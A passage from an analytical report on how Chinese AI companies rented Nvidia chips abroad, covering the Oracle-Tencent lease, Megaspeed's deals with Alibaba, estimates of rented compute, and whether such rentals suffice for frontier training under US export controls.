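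Five weeks after the first report, the Financial Times reported that Oracle had canceled the contract after US officials raised concerns with the company, as summarized in Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026). Senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had also visited Tencent and asked it to support Chinese chips. Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

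Oracle canceled the lease about two weeks before the November rule took effect, while such a lease was still lawful. If the report is right, American officials may have stopped a $7 billion rental without a legal order. Oracle had good reasons to keep the contract. It was borrowing heavily to build data centers and had recently agreed to pay interest of up to 8.65 percent, according to *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). But the pressure from Guangdong makes it hard to know how much Washington's intervention mattered. It is also unclear whether Tencent had used any of the chips by then, so the episode is better evidence of what Tencent wanted and Oracle was willing to supply than of computing power that Tencent received.

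By early December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were shifting spending from Nvidia chips to Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026).

### Chinese companies using chips inside the United States

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly rented Oracle servers in the United States that contained Nvidia's best chips. The Information reported this in 2024, citing two people with knowledge of the arrangement. The servers contained H100s and were for training AI models, according to Engadget's *TikTok's AI efforts reportedly exploit loopholes to use premium Nvidia chips*. The report is better evidence that ByteDance was a customer than of how much computing it did on the servers.

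Other Chinese companies had sought similar arrangements. Two people involved in the talks told The Information that China Telecom, a large state-owned carrier, had approached other cloud providers. One person said that Alibaba and Tencent had talked to Nvidia about getting chips for data centers they would run themselves in the United States. Nvidia said it supported new American data centers but did not address the reported talks, according to DCD's *Chinese companies exploiting sanctions loophole by accessing GPUs in the US*. Two smaller American cloud companies had refused to rent out H100s because doing so seemed to violate the spirit of the export controls.

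ByteDance and Tencent are restricted only because they are headquartered in China. Their dealings with Oracle therefore show what a large commercial developer could rent, but not that organizations on the Entity List could do the same.

ByteDance clearly rented a great deal of computing power abroad, but how much of it came from American companies is unknown. *ByteDance plans to sidestep U.S. sanctions by renting Nvidia GPUs*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that the company planned to spend up to $7 billion in 2025 on access to Nvidia chips outside China, a figure ByteDance denied. Its business with Nscale, a British cloud company, is better documented. Dina reports that Nscale's filings show nearly 75 percent of its 2025 sales came from ByteDance. Company filings are much stronger evidence than an unnamed source, but Nscale is not an American provider.

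Delivering a chip to an American data center is not an export, so a Chinese company's subsidiary can buy H100s for use in Virginia without a license, and its engineers in China can then log in to the servers. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), reports that Chinese companies could still lawfully build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad after the November 2026 rule. The article does not name a company that has done this, so it does not show whether it happens on a large scale.

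Chips in Virginia are easier for American officials to inspect and harder to smuggle into China than chips in Malaysia, but a developer can download the finished model from either place.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that could have produced better figures. It would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used for cyberattacks. It would also have let the Commerce secretary prohibit providers from serving particular customers. Reuters reported in August 2024 that the department had not finalized the rule.

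Two years later, BIS was still collecting basic information. Its enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese companies use Nvidia chips remotely (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). The review focuses on rentals in other countries, so it is unlikely to reveal how many chips Chinese companies use inside the United States.

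## What is documented about data centers in Southeast Asia and Japan

The chips that Tencent reportedly leased from Oracle were in Southeast Asia. Projects there account for the largest share of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Many of the chip owners are much less well known than Oracle. The best documented is Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba. Reuters reviewed Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025 and found contracts, deposits and loans totaling $13.3 billion.

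### How a tenant's promise pays for the chips

A company that buys AI chips before it has customers can lose heavily if nobody rents them. The usual contract with a large Chinese tenant removes most of that risk. The tenant commits to renting a set number of servers for several years, and lenders finance the servers because they expect the rent to repay the loans. A non-Chinese company then buys the servers, leases data center space for them and gives the tenant access. If the Hangzhou company promised to rent 10,000 chips for three years, a Singaporean owner with little money of its own might be able to buy them.

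Grunewald explains that this arrangement satisfied the headquarters test as long as neither the chip owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. The length of the rental and the source of the money did not matter.

Megaspeed's records show a version of this contract in which the tenant advanced much of the money. In May 2025, Megaspeed agreed to pay the Malaysian operator YTL DC South $897 million for 96 megawatts of data center capacity over seven years, with a $300 million bank guarantee, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

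Lenders to the data centers also care who the tenants are. Tom's Hardware reports that in February 2026 a data center company owned by Bain Capital told the lenders providing a $2.8 billion credit line that Megaspeed would no longer occupy its campus. The American cloud company Zenplayer took over the space.

### What Megaspeed bought, and for whom

Megaspeed grew out of 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state, and became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025). Bloomberg found in Malaysian and Indonesian customs data that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from 2023 through November 2025. More than half were Blackwell chips, Thairath Online reports.

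The $13.3 billion total in the internal records is much larger because it includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals as well as purchases. Alibaba appears repeatedly as a customer through a Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. The records do not show who ultimately used the computing power or whether Chinese companies logged in to it, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

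However, some of the purchases and rentals match so closely that they are probably parts of the same deal. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips for $547 million, and Apex had a $445 million agreement for the same number of "computing modules".

An even closer match involves the GB300, a Blackwell product. In July 2025 Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 modules for $804 million, plus $136 million of components. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, and each chip can do about 2.5 petaflops, or 2.5 quadrillion operations a second, with 16-bit numbers. If each module is one rack, the order provides

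249 × 72 × 2.5 = 44,820 petaflops.

The Straits Times lists a $1.1 billion supplementary agreement among Alibaba's deals. The agreement adds exactly 44,820 petaflops of capacity, to be delivered by February 28, 2026, so Megaspeed almost certainly ordered those racks to fill Alibaba's contract.

Reuters could not establish which of the transactions went through, but customs records suggest that most of the July order did. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Malaysian trade data showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. That is 98 percent of the 17,928 chips in the order, at nearly the same price per chip.

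Alibaba also seems to have paid for much of the hardware in advance. Two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440, under an agreement that runs through March 2028. The deposits come to about $3.45 million per system. A GB300 rack cost Speedmatrix $3.2 million, or $3.8 million with the additional components. If the systems were similar racks, the deposits covered roughly the whole purchase price.

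This calculation is less certain than the match in petaflops. Both entries amend the same agreement, so they may overlap. AsiaOne also describes the $1.52 billion as an order rather than a deposit. But Reuters had separately reported that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, so deposits of this size are plausible.

### The 50,000 chips Nvidia could not find

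If the smuggling allegations are true, some of Megaspeed's chips went to China and it had fewer to rent out in Malaysia. The US government began looking into the company in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed that month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

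Nvidia's ban did not stop the deliveries. Speedmatrix placed its GB300 order a month later with Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Nvidia has since said it does not plan to sell to Aivres. It is hard for a chip maker to cut off a landlord when other companies build and sell the servers.

In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. According to Grunewald, Nvidia found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

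Even so, Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that everything was where it should be. It may have been working from an incomplete list. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia's count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed was 50,000 too low. If that is the same gap, Nvidia could have found every chip it knew about without looking for the rest.

Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it found in those warehouses. Some of the chips may have been waiting to be installed, since the 17,544 GB300s had arrived only that November. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware in December 2025 that Megaspeed's business was a permitted cloud service and that there was "no evidence of diversion". Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling.

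Megaspeed's internal records do not establish whether it delivered chips to China. According to Parekh's summary, the Wall Street Journal reported that company documents showed Megaspeed arranging to send nearly $12 billion of Nvidia chips to companies in China, but not what it delivered. The records Reuters reviewed show no hardware reaching China. Megaspeed therefore had up to 136,000 chips to rent out by late 2025, but Nvidia's audit confirmed only 86,000.

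On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips to unauthorized users, but did not say they had done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Liang (2026) reports in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* that Alibaba called the listing erroneous, saying Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Alibaba's response addresses smuggling, but not whether Alibaba had so much control over Megaspeed's chips that it was in effect their owner.

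### When renting is close to owning

An owner normally pays for a chip, decides who uses it, loses money if its value falls and keeps it when a rental ends. A tenant can take on some of these roles without becoming the owner. If it takes on nearly all of them, the Singaporean company named on the invoice is only a front, and the tenant has obtained chips it needed a license to receive.

A long lease alone does not show this. Tencent's reported lease from Oracle was to run for five years, longer than Alibaba's agreement with Megaspeed, but Oracle is a large independent company with many other customers. It could have rented the chips to someone else when the lease ended.

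Megaspeed looks much less independent. Besides the deposits, Alibaba had a claim on its equipment. In June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged some of its hardware and intellectual property to Apex as security, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). Apex could claim the assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations, and the pledge was still active on November 11, 2026. This fits earlier reports that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral.

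Culper Research went further in May 2026, alleging that Alibaba may have channeled billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's purchases. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, so its allegation alone would be weak evidence. But Megaspeed's own records show deposits of that size, which supports the financial part of the allegation.

All this could be innocent. A customer that pays billions of dollars in advance will want security in case the supplier fails, just as a bank takes a mortgage without owning the house. The records also include a $50 million refund of a deposit, which suggests that at least some of the deposits were genuine. The evidence shows that Alibaba financed Megaspeed and had a claim on its assets, but it does not show that Alibaba controlled the chips.

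Megaspeed might also have failed the headquarters test if it was run from China. Its parent company, Swiftdata, is registered in Singapore. But Grunewald notes that when New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China. The research group C4ADS (2026) found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Chinese owners or directors do not automatically make a company Chinese under the test, but an office with two employees is weak evidence that a business this large had its headquarters in Singapore.

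The contracts and bank records could settle most of this. The most useful clause would be the one that determines who gets the chips after March 2028, when many of them will still be valuable. If Alibaba could then take them or buy them for a token price, the rental was really a purchase by installments. Investigators would also want to know

- whether Megaspeed could rent the chips to someone else or refuse an instruction from Alibaba;
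- who would bear the loss if the chips stood idle or fell in value;
- who appointed Megaspeed's managers and employed the engineers at the data centers;
- whether Megaspeed put any of its own money into the servers.

If Apex ever used its pledge to take the servers, it would be receiving restricted chips and would need a license. Alibaba's holding company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but that would not remove the license requirement, because the headquarters test does not depend on where a company is incorporated.

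The November 2026 rule covers large Chinese customers whoever owns the chips, so the distinction between owning and renting matters less for new rentals than it did. BIS also requires data centers and chip exporters to check for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control of their customers. Nvidia had already asked its cloud partners outside China to push out Chinese managers and investors.

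The distinction still matters for chips that arrived earlier. BIS describes the older license requirement in the November rule as covering chips "for" companies headquartered in China. A prosecutor could argue that racks ordered to fill Alibaba's contract were for Alibaba, even though Speedmatrix took delivery. But the same argument would make many ordinary rentals illegal in retrospect, since owners often bought chips with a particular tenant in mind. Proof that Alibaba controlled the chips would make a much stronger case than proof that it ordered them.

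### Other landlords and tenants

ByteDance turned to another Singaporean cloud provider, Aolani Cloud. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that ByteDance planned to use about 500 of Aolani's Blackwell systems in Malaysia, containing about 36,000 B200 chips. Aolani was buying the servers from Aivres, which also supplied Megaspeed, and the completed project was to cost more than $2.5 billion. Parekh writes that by November ByteDance was the anchor tenant for roughly $2.5 billion worth of Aolani's hardware.

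ByteDance also reportedly accounts for nearly 70 percent of the business of DayOne, a data center operator. That figure suggests how much ByteDance depends on rented facilities, but it doesn't show how many restricted chips the company uses, because operators earn their revenue largely from space and power.

The Journal reported in November 2026 that giant data centers in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for Chinese AI companies. The sites stretch from Johor, next to Singapore, to Senawang, farther north. The Journal also reported that Alibaba planned to use Nvidia servers at a Senawang site backed by the American investment firm BlackRock. Industry leaders told the Journal that Chinese demand could lift Malaysia to second place among the world's data center hubs, behind Virginia. These leaders build data centers, so they have an interest in predicting growth, and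 they spoke before the November rule.

Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were on course to import about $80 billion of AI chips in 2026, according to a former White House official whom Parekh cites. That would buy nearly 1.8 million chips at the roughly $45,000 that Megaspeed paid for each GB300. This figure is a rough upper limit on how fast Chinese rentals in these countries could have been growing. Chinese companies cannot have rented all the chips, because American companies also have large data centers in the region.

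Smaller Chinese technology companies also rent chips overseas, including outside Malaysia. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Chinese AI company, used Nvidia chips in Jakarta. ChinaTalk treats the number of chips INF Tech used as confirmed, which is rare for a rental.

Tencent gained access to 15,000 Blackwell chips through the Japanese cloud provider Datasection, according to a Financial Times report in December 2025. A Blackwell B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so those chips equal about 37,500 H100s, or roughly 50 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Japan is not among the five countries for which BIS added general license requirements. However, the rule's control on serving large Chinese customers applies to data centers everywhere, so a new deal of this kind in Japan would still need a license.

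### How much Chinese companies rent in total

Researchers compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, usually by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. ChinaTalk used this measure to add up all the AI computing power that Chinese companies owned or could use remotely in early 2026.

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
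|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

On these figures, rented chips provide about 36 percent of the total, more than any other source. That share runs from a quarter to a half if the rented amount varies within its range and the other amounts stay fixed.

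ChinaTalk estimated the rented part with a Monte Carlo simulation. It listed known or suspected projects and gave each a range of possible sizes. The largest source of uncertainty was an Oracle cluster for ByteDance in Johor. The simulation picked a random value from each range, added the values up, and repeated this many times. The middle result is the central estimate, and the spread of the results gives the estimate's range.

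The simulation is only as reliable as its input ranges. For American, European and other Asian data centers, ChinaTalk based those ranges partly on tender documents, which record very small purchases. It also multiplied the result by a factor to account for undiscovered rentals, and no one has good evidence for what that factor should be. The true amount could therefore easily be outside the 90 percent range.

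A colleague independently estimated how much computing power China's AI models need for training and serving users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This makes the total more credible but doesn't verify the rented share, because the total would be the same if Chinese companies rented half a million fewer H100-equivalents and smuggled half a million more.

In ChinaTalk's central figures, smuggled and rented chips together make up 52 percent of the total, close to Grunewald's estimate of "almost half." Rented chips account for more than two-thirds of the 52 percent.

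A different set of figures gives a slightly lower share. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counted allegations of diverted or missing chips worth almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It put that at a quarter of what China had legally imported or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million. Adding the 670,000 rented H100-equivalents in the IAPS estimate gives

(670,000 + 300,000) ÷ (670,000 + 300,000 + 1,200,000) ≈ 45 percent.

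Rented chips alone account for 31 percent. Grunewald may have reached his figure differently, but this calculation shows that "almost half" does not depend on ChinaTalk's higher estimate of rentals. In both calculations, rented chips provide at least twice as much computing power as smuggled ones, although the ranges are wide enough that this could be wrong.

Adding up the named deals is another way to check these estimates. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips come to about 238,000 H100-equivalents if exactly half were Blackwells and the rest were equal to H100s. ByteDance's planned chips from Aolani add 90,000 and Tencent's from Datasection add 37,500, for a total of about 365,000. That is more than half of the IAPS figure but only about a third of ChinaTalk's. The total also assumes that Megaspeed had all its chips and rented every one to Chinese companies, and that Aolani completed its project.

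Fairly specific reporting supports a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents. The rest of the estimates depends on projects of uncertain size, such as Oracle's in Johor, and on allowances for unreported rentals.

The American cloud companies could fill part of this gap. King (2026) writes in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of their computing power, if rented to Chinese companies, could be adding more than 60 percent to China's supply. ChinaTalk asked the four largest what share of their capacity serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

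## Whether rented compute can replace owned compute in frontier training

ChinaTalk's central estimate is that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents of computing capacity abroad. Meta's main AI laboratory alone used about that much at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But many competing Chinese companies share the rented chips, which are scattered over many sites, so the total doesn't establish whether any one of them could train a model as large as the best American ones.

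Companies can train frontier models on rented hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Renting a cluster on that scale is very different from renting a server by the month, as a university does.

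### What a large run needs

The largest models do not fit on one chip. Kimi K3, which the Beijing developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.78 trillion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 5.56 terabytes, so holding one copy takes about 70 H100s, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. During training, the chips must also store the planned change to each weight and other intermediate results, which brings the total to tens of terabytes.

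Developers split a frontier model and its training data across thousands of chips. The chips exchange results at every step, and if the network is slow, they spend much of their time waiting. Gupta and colleagues found that Tencent's training code for Hunyuan-Large turns on a feature that lets a chip read the memory of a chip in another server without going through either server's main processor. The feature requires a fast network between the servers.

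Chinese local authorities announced more than 500 AI computing centers in 2023 and 2024, but some stood empty while developers with money to spend could not find chips. The installed chips were mostly too old or too scattered to form a large cluster, according to Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), a history of Chinese developers' search for computing power.

A training run can last months, and one failed chip can stop it, so engineers regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and everything else they need to resume. Checkpoints are so large that the storage has to be close to the chips.

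A company that trains a model on rented servers overseas also has to get its training data to them. According to Huxiu, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 80 terabytes of data on 60 hard drives, because sending it over the network might have taken months. Their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers there, and they planned to bring back only the finished model weights, a few hundred gigabytes. Later customers logged in from China instead of travelling.

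Engineers also need low-level access to the machines to find faults and adjust how the chips communicate. Ordinary cloud services rarely allow this, but a large tenant can negotiate for it.

| Requirement | Multi-year lease of a cluster | Hourly rental |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of matching chips on one network | The owner can build the cluster to order | The customer gets what is free, often in small groups |
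| Months of uninterrupted use | The contract reserves the chips | The provider may have no chips free next month |
| Deep access to the machines | The tenant can rent bare metal and negotiate network settings | The provider usually fixes the settings |
| Storage close by | The tenant can reserve or install it | The customer uses the provider's standard storage |

Alibaba's agreement with Megaspeed was a multi-year lease, while the Chinese universities in the tender documents bought something much closer to hourly rental.

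### How many chips the largest runs take

The largest training run with a known size is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a Chinese developer wants to match it in 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, on Nvidia's B200. The chip can do 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, but 40 percent of that is a reasonable assumption for a large run, because chips lose time waiting for data and for each other. Each chip then contributes

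2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7 × 10²¹ operations,

and the run needs

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (7 × 10²¹) ≈ 71,000 chips.

If a B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, that is nearly 180,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will reach only 141,000 by early 2028. Horinger currently has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

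The largest single site with a known Chinese customer may be in Johor, Malaysia. Megaspeed signed for 96 megawatts of capacity with the operator YTL, and the New York Times reported that Megaspeed's subsidiary ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a YTL data center there, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). OpenAI had about 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2025. At that ratio, 96 megawatts would support about 88,000 H100-equivalents, half of what the example needs. Newer chips would provide more compute for the same power. Oracle's Johor cluster for ByteDance might be larger, but its size is uncertain.

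Chinese training runs seem to be much smaller than Grok 4's, although developers rarely publish enough to be sure. Moonshot disclosed neither the number and type of chips it used for K3's main training run nor the amount of data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each weight the model uses. K3 uses about 104 billion of its weights for each token. Moonshot trained the earlier K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and if it used twice as many for K3, the run took

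6 × 104 billion × 31 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations,

or 4 percent of Grok 4's total. The token count is a guess, but even three times as many tokens would bring K3 to only about an eighth of Grok 4.

The table shows how long known rentals would take to complete each run at 40 percent utilization.

| Rented chips | Run the size of Grok 4's | Run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance in Norway: 2,304 B200s | 7.6 years | 16 weeks |
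| Tencent through Datasection: 15,000 Blackwells, counted as B200s | 14 months | 17 days |
| Megaspeed's GB300s, matching Alibaba's contract: 17,544 | 11 months | 13 days |
| ByteDance through Aolani: 36,000 B200s (planned) | 6 months | 7 days |
| Tencent from Oracle: 100,000 chips, counted as H100s (canceled) | 5 months | 6 days |
| The November 2026 threshold: about 333 B200s | 53 years | 2 years |

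The training times are optimistic because they assume that each customer's chips are on one network. Tencent's chips from Oracle, for instance, were in several data centers. The smallest actual deal is for the Norwegian cluster, which Huxiu reports a ByteDance subsidiary began renting in May 2025. Even that cluster could train a model of roughly K3's size in under four months.

None of these rented clusters could supply as much compute in 90 days as Grok 4's training used, and the largest American training runs have probably grown since that model's release in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Rented clusters have therefore been large enough for the models Chinese developers build, but apparently not for runs as large as the biggest American ones.

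### Where Chinese models were trained

Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia (*China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, republished in The Irish Times, 2025). They said such training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20. They did not give the size of the clusters or say which versions of Alibaba's Qwen or ByteDance's Doubao were trained on them. Alibaba's contracts with Megaspeed make the account more credible, but they show only that Alibaba paid for enough chips abroad to train large models.

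DeepSeek was the exception. It was training in China and had built up a sizeable cluster of Nvidia chips before the US bans, the newspaper's sources said. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023.

Chinese chips were not ready to replace Nvidia's, even for companies that trained their models in China. In 2025 Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its next reasoning model on Ascend chips, but they ran into instability, software problems and slow communication between chips. DeepSeek repeatedly delayed the model. It later used about 1,000 Ascend chips to post-train V4-Pro, which means adjusting the model after its main training run. This was an advance, but the main run is usually much larger.

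Where Moonshot trained K3 is disputed. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused the company of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using other GB300s in Thailand, probably for training, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He said this broke US export rules. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House account, according to Stan's *White House* (2026). Using chips in Thailand remotely was generally legal at the time, so allegedly acquiring the servers would be the more serious matter.

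Wallstreetcn, by contrast, assumes that Moonshot had thousands of chips of the H100's generation but not large numbers of the newer racks that hold GB200s and GB300s. It infers this from Moonshot's technical report, so what Kratsios described could still be correct.

A third possibility is that Moonshot rented chips inside China. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, cites Bloomberg's report on Chinese financing documents that show the company renting 32 of these servers there. Grunewald writes that the servers belonged to a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. Even if they are accurate, Moonshot must have done most of K3's training elsewhere, because 32 servers normally hold 256 chips, which would need nearly three years for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

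### What Moonshot expects to lose

Moonshot itself estimated that the six-month gap between its major releases would double, people familiar with the matter told Reuters in a story carried by The Business Times. This estimate is the most direct evidence of how much rental matters to a leading Chinese developer. The extra six months would be almost as long as the average lag between Chinese and American models since 2023, which Epoch AI puts at seven months.

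The estimate assumes that Moonshot loses all access to overseas computing power, but Moonshot may keep some. The estimate also depends on what counts as a major release. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 and K3 a year later, so major releases are six months apart only if some of the versions in between count.

Moonshot is unusually exposed because it rents its training compute and prioritizes overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). It had planned to use B300s in Indonesia from 2027 under a $150 million deal. The chips were reportedly for K4, which *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) describes as significantly larger than K3. Moonshot scrapped the deal after BIS announced the November rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia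 Chips*.

At the late-November market price of $7.19 per B300 per hour, $150 million would buy about 21 million chip-hours, enough to run about 2,400 chips for a year. If each chip did as much work as the B200 in the example, together they would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot probably negotiated a lower price, which would have bought more chip-hours. So the deal could have covered a training run several times the size estimated for K3, but probably not one as large as Grok 4's.

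Another developer, Z.ai, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. One person told Reuters that the new chip restrictions could push the release into 2027. But Z.ai was already behind schedule when the restrictions took effect, so not all of the delay results from losing rented chips.

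### Work that scattered chips can do

Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a minority of research and development spending on compute, in an analysis that includes the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest goes to research and experiments. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power roughly equally between research and development and inference. If final runs took less than half of the research and development share, they took less than about a quarter of the total.

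Experiments are the easiest work to split across data centers. A team can test ten ideas on ten small models in ten data centers, because the tests run independently until the team compares the results. Developers can also split up the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. Each copy of the model can produce text separately, and the developer only has to collect the files.

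Reinforcement learning is harder to spread across data centers because the model keeps changing. Remote copies can produce answers for grading, but the developer then has to update the weights and send them back. Sending all of K3's weights over a dedicated 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 75 minutes. That is much too slow for ordinary training, where chips exchange results at every step, but tolerable if the remote copies can work for a while with slightly old weights.

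Serving users needs even less coordination. Each copy of the model runs independently, so a company can put copies wherever it finds chips. At 70 H100s per copy, about ten copies of K3 would fit under the November rule's threshold. Alibaba and ByteDance already served overseas customers from Southeast Asia in 2025, The Irish Times reports. Moonshot looked for Nvidia chips in Europe mainly for inference, though it also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

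### Training at home and inference abroad

Until the November rule, many Chinese developers did their heaviest training abroad and served users at home. SemiAnalysis expects this to reverse, with training moving to China and inference running overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

The rule itself gives developers a reason to split the work this way. It makes large clusters abroad hard to rent, but only the training run needs one. Inference can continue on smaller rentals. If a developer publishes its weights, foreign cloud companies can also serve the model on their own chips, so the developer doesn't have to rent any. Huxiu reports that Moonshot has been working with several American cloud companies to host K3 in return for a share of the revenue.

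China also has enough chips for some large runs. Several internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s, enough to complete a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations in about two months if a company put all its chips on one network. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to deploy at least 160,000 Ascend chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have already trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible.

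The first argument against the forecast is that Chinese chips are better suited to inference than to training. Chinese companies have increasingly used them for inference while preferring Nvidia's for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied primarily on Nvidia. Given the choice, a developer would probably keep training on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips for inference. Moving training to China would mean running the harder task on weaker chips or using up the few good chips available there, and Huawei cannot soon supply enough chips to make up for this.

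Serving users in China will also compete with training for those chips. Doubao has more than 200 million daily users, and Huxiu reports that serving such demand was already taking computing power from training and slowing the development of new models. Daily use in China reached about 500 trillion tokens in June 2026, nearly four times the level six months earlier. Developers are unlikely to move most of this inference overseas, so the second half of the forecast is mainly about how they will serve foreign customers.

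Even the business of renting out chips for inference is uncertain. Nanos and colleagues write that data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule.

Chinese companies are more likely to move training back to China than to move inference abroad. Moving training is easiest for large internet companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which have money and other large businesses to fall back on. Moonshot, by contrast, had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after releasing K3 because it was running out of chips, and it now has to find somewhere else to train K4.

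## Whether Chinese rules and political risk limit training abroad

Some argue that training abroad would have stayed limited whatever Washington did, because the Chinese government wants its companies' data and models at home. The newsletter Geopolitechs made part of this argument in 2024. It said companies could get around the chip shortage by sending training data overseas and bringing the finished weights back, but that China's strict and unclear rules on exporting data were an obvious constraint. In practice, those rules matter much less for training a general language model than for using people's conversations with it.

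### Which training data may leave China

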